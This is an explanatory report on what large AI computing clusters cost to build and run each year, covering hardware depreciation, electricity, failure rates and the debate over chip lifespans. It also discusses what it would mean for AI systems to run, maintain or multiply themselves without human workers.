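# What large AI systems cost to run and staff, and whether they could run without human workers

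## What a large AI system consists of and what has to be paid for every year

A large AI system consists of specialized computer chips, on which a company trains and runs artificial intelligence models, and the buildings, power supply and people that keep the chips working. The largest systems contain hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars to build. After construction, the company must keep paying for electricity, for technicians and engineers to maintain the machines, and for new chips to replace those that wear out or become outdated. The size of this yearly bill and the amount of human work it covers are relevant to the claim that AI could one day run, repair or multiply itself without human workers.

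### From chip to data center

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models need. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were developed from chips for computer graphics, and Nvidia sells the most of them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, one such chip needs roughly a kilowatt of electricity at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven.

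A server is one machine that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, usually comes eight to a server. Servers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia sells its newer GB200 chips as a complete rack of 72 GPUs, the NVL72. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power draw of such a rack at over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data center that does other work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) counts the NVL72 as 18 servers with four GPUs each, while other sources count the whole rack as one server. Figures "per server" are therefore comparable only between sources that count the same way.

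A cluster is a group of many servers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The data center is the building or group of buildings that houses the cluster, with a substation to bring in power, backup generators (usually diesel) and cooling equipment. In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a water circuit, and large units outside the building release the heat into the air.

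Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. During training, the machines process huge amounts of data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. In synchronous training, all accelerators advance in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Inference means running the trained model for users. Each request uses only a small part of the cluster, and a broken server disrupts only the requests it was handling.

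Training and inference also differ in how busy they keep the hardware. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers average 80 percent of their maximum computing level over a year and that inference servers will reach only 20 percent by 2030, because owners must install enough machines for the busiest hours. They based these assumptions on conversations with industry experts and write that they have little measured data to check them against. If the assumptions are roughly right, the same machine does much more computation per year in training than in serving users.

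### Building cost and recurring cost

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that building a data center costs $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power available to the computing equipment. Of that, $26 billion goes to servers and networking, and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works.

Recurring cost is what the owner must spend every year to keep the system working. It has five main items:

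- replacement hardware, for machines that wear out or become outdated
- electricity, for the computers and for cooling them
- repair, meaning parts and service for servers, cooling and power equipment
- staff on site, such as technicians, guards and managers
- staff elsewhere, including the engineers who operate the cluster remotely and the people who build, correct and supervise the AI

Water, property taxes and the cost of holding land come on top, but they are small by comparison.

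Replacement hardware is easy to overlook because accountants count it as capital spending, along with the original purchase. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), follows the usual practice in its financial model, treating computing equipment and construction as capital expenditures and electricity, maintenance and staffing as operating expenses. That division suits an investor, but operating expenses include only the cost of running today's machines until they fail, and a system that has to exist in ten years also needs new machines.

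The remedy is to spread each purchase over the years it lasts. Epoch AI does this in a model of a typical 1-gigawatt data center owned by a large US cloud company. It multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor,

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where n is the lifetime in years and r the yearly cost of the money tied up. With r at zero and a five-year life the factor would be 0.20, a fifth of the price each year. Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Applied to the building costs above, these give about $6.2 billion a year for computing hardware and $1.6 billion for the facility. Electricity comes to roughly $0.6 billion on the model's inputs. Epoch's own total is $8.5 billion a year, so computing hardware makes up nearly three quarters of it. The result depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts: the total is about $13 billion if it lasts three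 years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

That model covers only the data center, so it omits the substantial expense of the researchers and engineers who develop the AI from offices in other cities. At the AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 percent of total spending, leaving around two fifths for everything else, including salaries.

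### Three ways a cost can grow

Some costs rise in proportion to the size of the system. Twice as many accelerators of the same type need twice as many replacements and, if they are equally busy, twice the electricity.

Other costs rise more slowly as a site grows. A site with twice the machines does not need two site managers or twice as many guards at the gate. Epoch AI suggests that one 5-gigawatt data center might be cheaper to build than five 1-gigawatt ones, because the owner needs approval in only one place. The overall savings from size are harder to establish. In Epoch's cost model, a 1-gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, down from $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site in an earlier version. But the newer version also assumes different servers and updated prices, so the drop cannot be attributed to size.

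A third group of costs grows faster than the system does. The main example is time lost in synchronous training. Suppose 1,000 servers have one fault a day in total, and each fault stops the whole job for an hour. The loss is 1,000 server-hours a day. With 2,000 equally reliable servers, there are two faults a day and each idles all 2,000, so the loss is 4,000 server-hours. In general, with N servers, p faults per server per day and t hours per stop, the daily loss is p × t × N². Doubling the cluster quadruples the loss and doubles the share of time lost. This holds only while stops are a small part of the day, and owners can reduce the loss by shortening stops or making the machines more reliable.

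Coordinating more machines can also lower efficiency when nothing breaks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports how much of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity was used to train a mid-sized model, Llama 3 70B. Going from 64 to 2,048 GPUs lowered the share from 38.1 to 35.5 percent with 8-bit numbers, and from 54.5 to 53.7 percent with 16-bit numbers. These drops are small, but 2,048 GPUs is a small cluster by current standards. Meta reached 41 percent when it trained the larger Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, compared with about 54 percent in the benchmarks of that model on 2,304 GPUs. Some of the gap may come from better software in the later tests.

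When the three patterns combine, total cost and unit cost (recurring cost divided by the useful computation delivered) can move in opposite directions. The figures in the table are invented. Hardware, power and repair cost $10,000 per accelerator per year, staff costs grow slowly, and the share of time lost to stops grows with the size of the cluster. A "useful accelerator-year" is one accelerator making progress for a year.

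| Accelerators | Hardware, power, repair | Staff | Total per year | Time lost | Cost per useful accelerator-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 million | $20 million | $120 million | 1% | $12,121 |
| 20,000 | $200 million | $24 million | $224 million | 2% | $11,429 |
| 40,000 | $400 million | $30 million | $430 million | 4% | $11,198 |
| 80,000 | $800 million | $40 million | $840 million | 8% | $11,413 |

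As a system grows from 10,000 to 40,000 accelerators, its yearly bill more than triples, but its unit cost falls by about 8 percent because the staff bill is spread over more machines. At 80,000, the cost of lost time outweighs that saving and the unit cost rises. With better reliability, the unit cost would not start rising until the system was larger. Claims that AI is getting more expensive to run and that it is getting cheaper to run can therefore both be true of the same system, if the first refers to the yearly bill and the second to the unit cost.

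New generations of chips have affected unit cost much more than any of this. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Total spending and electricity use still rose because companies bought so many more chips.

### The example cluster

To keep the sums simple, this section uses an imaginary cluster with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, which draws 150 megawatts and contains $5 billion of computing hardware. These are assumed figures, chosen because they are round, and they equal 1.5 kilowatts and $50,000 per accelerator. The $5 billion excludes the building, which would add a little over $2 billion at Epoch's ratio of construction to computing costs.

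The power figure is consistent with the H100's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database of GPU clusters give a formula for peak demand that multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82, to account for other equipment, and then by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and AI data centers average a PUE of about 1.14, so each chip accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts.

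A GB200 needs more power because its GPUs draw 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 2.1 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. Cooling and power losses at full load raise this to between 2.5 and 2.9 kilowatts, depending on the site's efficiency, so 100,000 GPUs need 250 to 290 megawatts at peak. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity according to Epoch AI, or very roughly 150 to 235 megawatts here. The assumed 150 megawatts is at the bottom of that range, so the electricity bill for a GB200 cluster could be about 50 percent higher.

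Newer hardware costs more per GPU. Patel and Nishball put an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 including storage and networking, or about $31,000 per GPU, and a GB200 rack at $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per GPU. Epoch's $26 billion per gigawatt also works out at about $54,000 per GPU for a GB200, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from the investor newsletter Data Gravity, describes purchase orders for the successor rack, the GB300, at just under $5 million, or $69,000 per GPU before most of the networking. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack for the generation after that, and notes that Nvidia has never confirmed list prices.

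The example therefore combines the power draw and server size of an H100 cluster with the price of a GB200 cluster. This is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but a buyer of the newest chips in late 2026 should expect to pay $7 billion or more for 100,000 of them. The scale is realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, which is consistent with the 2.1 kilowatts per chip above.

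### What "running without people" can mean

The claim that AI can run without people has at least three meanings, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is unattended operation, which means that the system runs for a limited time with nobody working on it. To test this, an owner would withdraw everyone, including the engineers who restart jobs remotely, and measure how long the cluster keeps delivering an agreed share of its normal computation. That time depends on how often machines fail, how many spares are already connected and how long outside power lasts. Every working system can run unattended for a few minutes, so the claim is informative only if it specifies a period.

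Self-maintenance is far more demanding, because the system must repair and replace every part indefinitely without human work. Testing for this means listing every part, including transformers and pumps, and checking who or what made and installed its replacement. A robot that swaps failed servers takes over a technician's task, but the system does not maintain itself if people build the robot or staff the factory that makes the new servers.

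The third claim is that AI systems could also increase in number without human workers. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She separates staying powered and repaired from making more copies, which would eventually require mining raw materials, manufacturing chips and building new power sources. A population of machines that only replaced its losses would not meet her definition. The test for growth is how long the whole stock of machines would take to double with no human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra expects AI to pass this test fairly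 soon, while Lee thinks it may never do so.

A system that passed the growth test would also maintain itself, and a system that maintained itself could run unattended. Passing a weaker test does not show that a system would pass a stronger one. If a cluster ran untouched for a month, that would show it had enough spare capacity for a month, but not who would make its next set of chips.

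## Working out the yearly cost of hardware replacement and electricity

New computing hardware is the largest item in a cluster's yearly bill. The simplest estimate divides the purchase price by the useful life, which is the number of years for which the owner expects to use the machines:

yearly replacement cost = purchase price ÷ useful life

Dividing the example cluster's $5 billion hardware cost by its years of use gives $1.67 billion a year over three years, $1.0 billion over five and $0.83 billion over six. Accountants call this calculation straight-line depreciation. Actual payments can be less even. An owner who buys every machine at once pays $5 billion at the start and nothing more until the machines need replacing, while an owner who replaces a fifth of the cluster each year pays about $1 billion a year.

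If the owner resells the machines, the resale price is subtracted from the purchase price before dividing by the years of use. A cluster sold for $2 billion after three years has cost $1.0 billion a year, the same as one that runs for five years and has no resale value. Multiplying the purchase price by Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, which allows for the cost of the money tied up in the machines, gives $1.2 billion a year. The example budget uses the simple five-year figure of $1.0 billion.

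### Adding electricity

The example cluster draws 150 megawatts. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 1.31 million megawatt-hours (1.31 terawatt-hours). At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $92 million a year.

The assumed price is fairly close to the one implied by Epoch AI's cost model of a 1-gigawatt data center. The model's electricity bill of roughly $0.6 billion a year comes to $68 per megawatt-hour if the site draws its full gigawatt all year, or $86 if it averages 80 percent. The exact price matters little here, since the example cluster's bill would be $131 million even at $100 per megawatt-hour.

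The 150 megawatts covers the whole site, including cooling. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.14, cooling and power losses take about 18 of the 150 megawatts and account for $11 million of the bill. An estimate that starts from the computers' power alone has to add this overhead. If the computers alone drew 150 megawatts, the site would need 171 megawatts, which would cost $105 million a year. Few clusters draw full power every hour, however. At an average of 60 to 80 percent of full power, the example cluster's electricity would cost $55 million to $74 million a year.

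The first two lines of the example cluster's budget are therefore:

| Item | Yearly cost | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement hardware | $1.0 billion | $0.83 billion (six-year life) to $1.67 billion (three-year life) |
| Electricity | $92 million | $55 million (60% load) to $131 million ($100 per megawatt-hour) |

Hardware costs about eleven times as much as electricity. Extending the hardware's useful life from five years to six saves $167 million a year, more than the entire electricity bill. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the economics of data centers, similarly concludes that because chips are so expensive, an owner choosing a power source should consider first how soon it is available, then what it costs to build, and last the price of the electricity.

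The buildings and power equipment wear out more slowly, over 12 to 20 years by the essay's estimate. The example cluster's facility, at a little over $2 billion, would then cost roughly $115 million to $190 million a year. The budget covers only computing hardware, so the full cost of the site includes this amount too.

### When to replace a chip that still works

A chip leaves service either because it breaks or because a newer chip would make better use of its place. A broken chip earns nothing until someone repairs or replaces it, but an outdated chip still works, so the owner can choose how long to keep it.

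Companies replace much of their hardware today to keep up with competitors. An AI system that ran without people and had no competitors could keep its outdated chips until they broke, so it would need fewer new ones each year.

An owner should keep an old chip as long as

revenue from the chip > its running cost + the value of the power and space it occupies.

The calculation leaves out the purchase price because the owner cannot recover it by switching the chip off. The value of the power and space is the most the owner could earn by using them for something else. If the site has power and room to spare, that value is zero, and the chip's income only has to cover its running cost. Each accelerator in the example cluster uses 1.5 kilowatts, so its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Leaving aside repairs and staff, the owner should keep running it if it earns more than that.

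The answer changes when power is scarce. Suppose a site has no spare power and new chips do three times as much work per watt as the old ones, which is roughly the gap Epoch AI finds between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024). One megawatt runs 667 of the example cluster's accelerators. Buying enough new chips to use that megawatt would cost $33 million at the example cluster's prices, or $6.7 million a year over five years. The same price per watt is reasonable for both generations because Epoch AI finds that power draw per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat. Electricity costs $0.6 million a year per megawatt in either case. If customers pay the same price for the same work, the new chips bring in three times as much revenue.

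The table compares the two choices for one megawatt over one year.

| Revenue per old chip per hour | Old chips, after electricity | New chips, after electricity and purchase | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $1.7 million | −$0.3 million | Keep |
| $0.57 | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | Equal |
| $1.00 | $5.2 million | $10.2 million | Replace |
| $2.00 | $11.1 million | $27.8 million | Replace |

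At $1.00 an hour, the old chips bring in nearly ten times what their electricity costs, but the owner should still replace them because new chips would earn about twice as much from the same power. Below $0.57 an hour, the gain is too small to pay for the new chips. High computing prices therefore shorten the life of old chips when power is scarce, but lengthen it when power is plentiful, because the owner can then keep them running alongside new ones.

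New racks may draw too much power for an old building. In *From Fab To Token*, a 2026 talk on SemiAnalysis's research, Nanos says Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks draw 190 to 200 kilowatts, about twenty times as much as an ordinary rack. Nanos expects 600-kilowatt racks by the end of 2027. If refitting the site cost as much as building a new one, the break-even point would rise from $0.57 to about $0.70 an hour, based on Epoch AI's construction costs.

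The gain from new chips also depends on the job. Nanos shows a benchmark, which he calls cherry-picked, in which an H100 system produced text for over $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a GB200 system did so for less than 10 cents. The benchmark measures fast responses to individual users, which depend heavily on the network between chips. The GB200's network is far better than the H100's, but its chips do arithmetic less than twice as fast. An owner whose customers want fast responses would replace H100s much sooner than the threefold example suggests, while an owner running slow background jobs might keep them.

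It is also unclear how long power will stay scarce. Nanos expects chip production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, to be the main limit. SemiAnalysis forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be more empty data center space than chips to fill it. If that is right, there will be no new chips to replace many of the old ones, and their owners will have good reason to keep them.

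### The dispute over useful life

The large cloud companies state in their accounts how long they expect their equipment to last. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's October 2026 earnings call, in which the company gave expected lives of 6 years for servers and network equipment and 7 to 40 years for data centers.

In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and show that it added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. The same month, Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This lowered Meta's depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, about 4 percent of its profit for the year, according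 to the annual report passages in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex* gives a useful life of five to six years for servers and network equipment at Microsoft and the other three. Microsoft's most recent change was to raise the useful life of its data center buildings from 15 years to 25 in mid-2026, according to Barchart's *Microsoft’s Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4*.

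Critics argue that these hardware lifespans are too long and therefore inflate profits. In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice a common fraud. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay treats GPUs as worthless after three years because newer designs make them irrelevant.

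The yearly cost of equipment depends on how long it lasts. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. If 65 percent goes to servers and networking, as it did at Alphabet in the third quarter, that equipment will cost $79 billion a year spread over six years, $95 billion over five or $158 billion over three. If it lasts three years, assuming six understates the cost of the 2026 purchases by $79 billion a year, and Burry's total would be too low. If it lasts five, the understatement is $16 billion a year.

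In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, Cooper (2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can both be right to give different lives for the same server. A company that replaces its servers early can also expect to sell them, which lowers its yearly charge. A company that chooses too long a life eventually has to report the mistake. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it retired early, around the time it shortened its estimates.

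These arguments are stronger as a defense against the accusation of fraud than as evidence of how long the chips will last. Under the accounting rules, a company that changes its estimate spreads the remaining value over the remaining years and does not revise past profits. An owner that expects a $50,000 accelerator to last six years will have charged $25,000 in depreciation after three years. If it then decides that the chip will last only four years, it must charge the other $25,000 in the fourth year. By then, the owner has reported three years of overstated profits. Cooper regards this treatment as a larger problem for investors than the honesty of the estimates. He also notes that US rules do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, which can make the early charges too low when some parts wear out sooner than others.

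Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the critics in November 2026 by arguing that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips can remain useful but considers this only part of the answer. Even if the accounts are right, the investment could earn less than its owners could get elsewhere. A company whose old chips still work well may also have to buy new ones to keep up with competitors.

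The best evidence on actual use comes from Epoch AI, which measured how long companies keep using a given chip to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. The median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. This suggests that a three-year life is too short, especially as chips remain in wide use after frontier training moves to newer ones. But these figures count from the chip's release, so a company that buys it a year later gets only about three years of frontier use. To get five or six years from the chip, the company would have to use it for other work, such as serving users, for the last two or three.

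Rental prices are a way to test whether it does. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and the rent for an old model reflects what customers will pay for it. At the example cluster's prices, a chip that customers rent around the clock needs to earn these amounts:

| What the rent covers | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.11 |
| Electricity and purchase over six years | $1.06 |
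| Electricity and purchase over five years | $1.25 |
| Electricity and purchase over three years | $2.01 |

If a five-year-old chip still rents for 50 cents an hour, that is evidence of a useful life of at least five years. But if its rent had been that low from the start, the owner would never have recovered the purchase price. Knowing that old GPUs "still rent" is therefore of little use without knowing the price and the share of hours they are busy. Rajgopal also cautions that prices for used chips swing with shortages and gluts. High rents in 2026, when buyers could not get all the new chips they wanted, would not show what the same chips will earn once supply catches up.

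Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this because the income statements of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation as a separate expense, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. A new US rule will require companies to report it separately, but most will not have to do so until 2028. Five years remains a sensible central estimate of the useful life of the example cluster's hardware. It matches Amazon's shorter figure and assumes that chips do less demanding work for their last year or more.

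### Why spending rises even when machines last

Companies' spending on new machines has risen steeply, whereas it would be fairly stable if they were only replacing old ones. The four largest spenders invested over $400 billion in 2025, and Fitzgerald's tally shows that their plans for 2026 grew during the year.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 | Increase (between midpoints) |
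|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | up to 21% |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | up to 14% |

These totals include buildings and equipment for other businesses, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also depend on accounting choices. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion after it began spreading data center leases over 25 years instead of 15, although its spending plans had not changed. Microsoft later cut the forecast to $170 billion because of delays in capacity it gets from other companies.

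Depreciation lags behind this spending. Mint's February 2026 example assumes that Alphabet spends $108 billion on servers in one year. Spreading that cost over six years adds $18 billion to annual depreciation, almost as much as Alphabet's total depreciation of $21 billion in 2025. Its annual depreciation would therefore keep rising for some time even if its purchases stopped growing.

One reason for the growth is that chip designers bring out new models quickly. Nvidia's current racks link 72 GPUs, and Nanos expects systems that link 144, 288 and 576 in 2027. A competitor with newer chips can offer the same service at a lower price. Rajgopal draws on the investor Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the amount a company has to spend to keep its competitive position and sales. For an AI company, this amount can be larger than its depreciation, because it has to match what its rivals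 buy to keep its position.

Companies also want more computing power in total, both to train larger models and to serve more users. According to Epoch AI, leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Amazon, Alphabet and the other large spenders expect to spend even more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars. The expansion is already using up most of their spare cash. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70 percent less than a year earlier.

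Memory has made the machines more expensive. High-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits next to the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three companies make most of it, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. By then, demand from AI had also pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles, and the pressure on prices continued in 2026. Nanos puts AI's share of the silicon wafers used for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, at 12 percent in 2023 and expects it to exceed 60 percent in 2027. If more expensive memory raised the price of the example cluster's hardware by 10 percent, replacement would cost an extra $100 million a year, more than the cluster spends on electricity.

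Over longer periods, the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, and the computation per watt about every 2.7 years, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, an owner could replace the example cluster's computing power after five years for $1.25 billion, a quarter of the original price. The new cluster would need about 42 megawatts, and its electricity would cost $25 million a year. An owner who wanted no more computation than before would therefore have to set aside only about $250 million a year for the next machines, instead of the $1.0 billion in the budget, which over five years would buy a cluster with four times the computing power.

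Demand has grown faster than this saving. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as it did a year earlier, so buyers as a group must spend about 1.9 times as much to take up all the new capacity. The four companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.84 times that of a year earlier, which is close to this estimate even though that spending includes much besides chips.

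## Estimating how often machines fail and what the failures cost

The example cluster's hardware and electricity cost about $1.09 billion a year whether or not the machines are doing useful work. Failures waste part of that money, and the amount depends on how often machines fail and how much of the cluster each failure stops.

### From one server to a whole cluster

If a cluster has N servers and each fails on average r times a day, the cluster has N × r failures a day. The average time between failures is therefore

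gap = 1 / (N × r).

If a cluster has ten times as many servers, the average time between failures is a tenth as long. A server that fails 2.3 times per 1,000 days works for an average of 435 days before it fails. A cluster of 1,250 such servers has a failure about every 8 hours on average, and the example cluster, with 12,500, has one every 50 minutes. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance that a gap between failures lasts longer than t is e^(−t/g), where g is the average gap. About 30 percent of the example cluster's gaps would then be longer than an hour, and 18 percent would be shorter than ten minutes.

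The same formula works for individual parts. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that assumes five years between failures for each link from a server's network card to a switch. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one link each, the first failure would come after 26 minutes on average.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked the formula against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs use 128 times as many, so the formula predicts 8.9 hours between failures, and the measured figure was 7.9 hours. The formula fitted well for jobs of 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. Smaller jobs were less predictable, mostly because people used them for experiments that caused several related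 failures. For 131,072 GPUs the formula predicts 14 minutes between failures, but that is far beyond the sizes Meta checked.

The cost of a failure depends on the kind of work. In synchronous training, one failed server stops all 12,500, because each step needs results from every accelerator. The operators' software has to find the faulty server, bring in a spare, restart the job and reload the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and its training state. If this takes ten minutes, the example cluster loses 16,667 accelerator-hours.

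When a server used for inference fails, the owner loses only that server's capacity until it returns. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on a new type of accelerator, reports that the time to return a faulty server to service fell from 116 hours to 12 as the company automated the process. A server with eight accelerators would lose 931 accelerator-hours with the longer repair time and 95 with the shorter one, both far less than the loss from the ten-minute training stop.

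Some inference systems lose more capacity when a machine fails. Operators spread the largest models over many servers, so one failure can stop the whole group that serves a copy of the model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) proposes a faster recovery method for such groups. The loss is still limited to one group. If a copy of the model occupied 40 servers with eight accelerators each, a ten-minute stop would lose about 53 accelerator-hours.

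### Measured failure rates

Operators have published failure counts for several clusters. The table converts them to a common unit and applies each rate to the example cluster.

| System | What the operator counted | Events per 1,000 servers per day | Gap with 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, job on about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of the job | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, 8,000-GPU research cluster (A100) | Job failures linked to faulty servers | 2.34 | 49 minutes |
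| Meta, Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs (H100) | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs (B200) | Recorded failure events | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Meta, 16,000-GPU research cluster (A100) | Job failures linked to faulty servers | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Lablup, same cluster | Training runs that ended abnormally | 7.1 | 16 minutes |

The Llama 3 rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 7.8 a day on 2,048 servers. The true rate is somewhat higher if the job used fewer servers for part of the time. The rate of 2.3 comes from a later Meta job described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

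The B200 figures come from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, the company whose software managed the cluster. Lablup's staff recorded 17 failures on 63 servers in 55 days. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 8 per 1,000 server-days, allowing for chance alone. The same cluster appears twice in the table because Lablup also counted training runs that ended abnormally, and found 23 in 1,294 hours on 60 servers.

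These definitions differ too much to rank the clusters by reliability. A count of job interruptions includes software bugs, while a count of hardware events leaves out most of them. The measured failure rate also depends on how closely the operator checks for faults. Kokolis and colleagues found that the rate appeared to rise whenever Meta added a new automatic health check, because the check revealed faults that had probably been there before. On Meta's larger research cluster, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024.

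New types of hardware can fail much more often. Microsoft's team had an average of 5.52 disruptions a day when it first used more than 1,600 new accelerators. That is up to 3.5 disruptions per 1,000 accelerators per day, twelve times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Within a few months, a job on 2,048 of the accelerators had run for over 79 hours without interruption. IBM reported a lower rate of hardware failure, 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE*. If the percentages refer to servers, that is 0.7 to 1.7 failures per 1,000 servers per day.

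The rate of 2.3 is a reasonable starting point for the example cluster because it comes from the largest job in the table. It may be optimistic for an owner with less experience than Meta or with newer machines.

### What goes wrong

Salpekar and colleagues classify the 678 unexpected interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job.

| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 22.9% |
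| Devices on the server's internal connection (PCIe), including storage drives and GPUs | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Storage drives (SSDs) | 4.4% |
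| All others | 3.0% |

Meta attributes 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. The categories that are plainly hardware add up to about 60 percent, so Meta must also count some of the others as hardware, such as silent data corruption, timeouts or maintenance stops.

The most common causes of failure can change as operators fix the worst problems. GPU computation errors were once Meta's leading cause, but fell to fourth place after engineers began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. Memory then became the leading cause. Trouble with PCIe devices, once negligible, grew to 18 percent, partly because a bug in the drives' built-in software stopped them from saving data. In the small B200 cluster, faults in the links between GPUs in the same server caused the most failures, 5 of 17.

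Better hardware would not prevent every stop. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three months of incidents at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In 17.3 percent of them, engineers had deliberately restarted the job to change its code or data. In a separate month of large jobs, user code caused 41 of the 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access.

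### Slow machines

A machine can hold up a job without failing. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mycroft*, describe how a delay spreads when GPUs pass data around a ring. If one GPU sends its data late, its neighbor receives it late and passes it on late, until the whole ring runs at the pace of its slowest GPU. Other groups of GPUs then have to wait for that ring, and the stall can spread through a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

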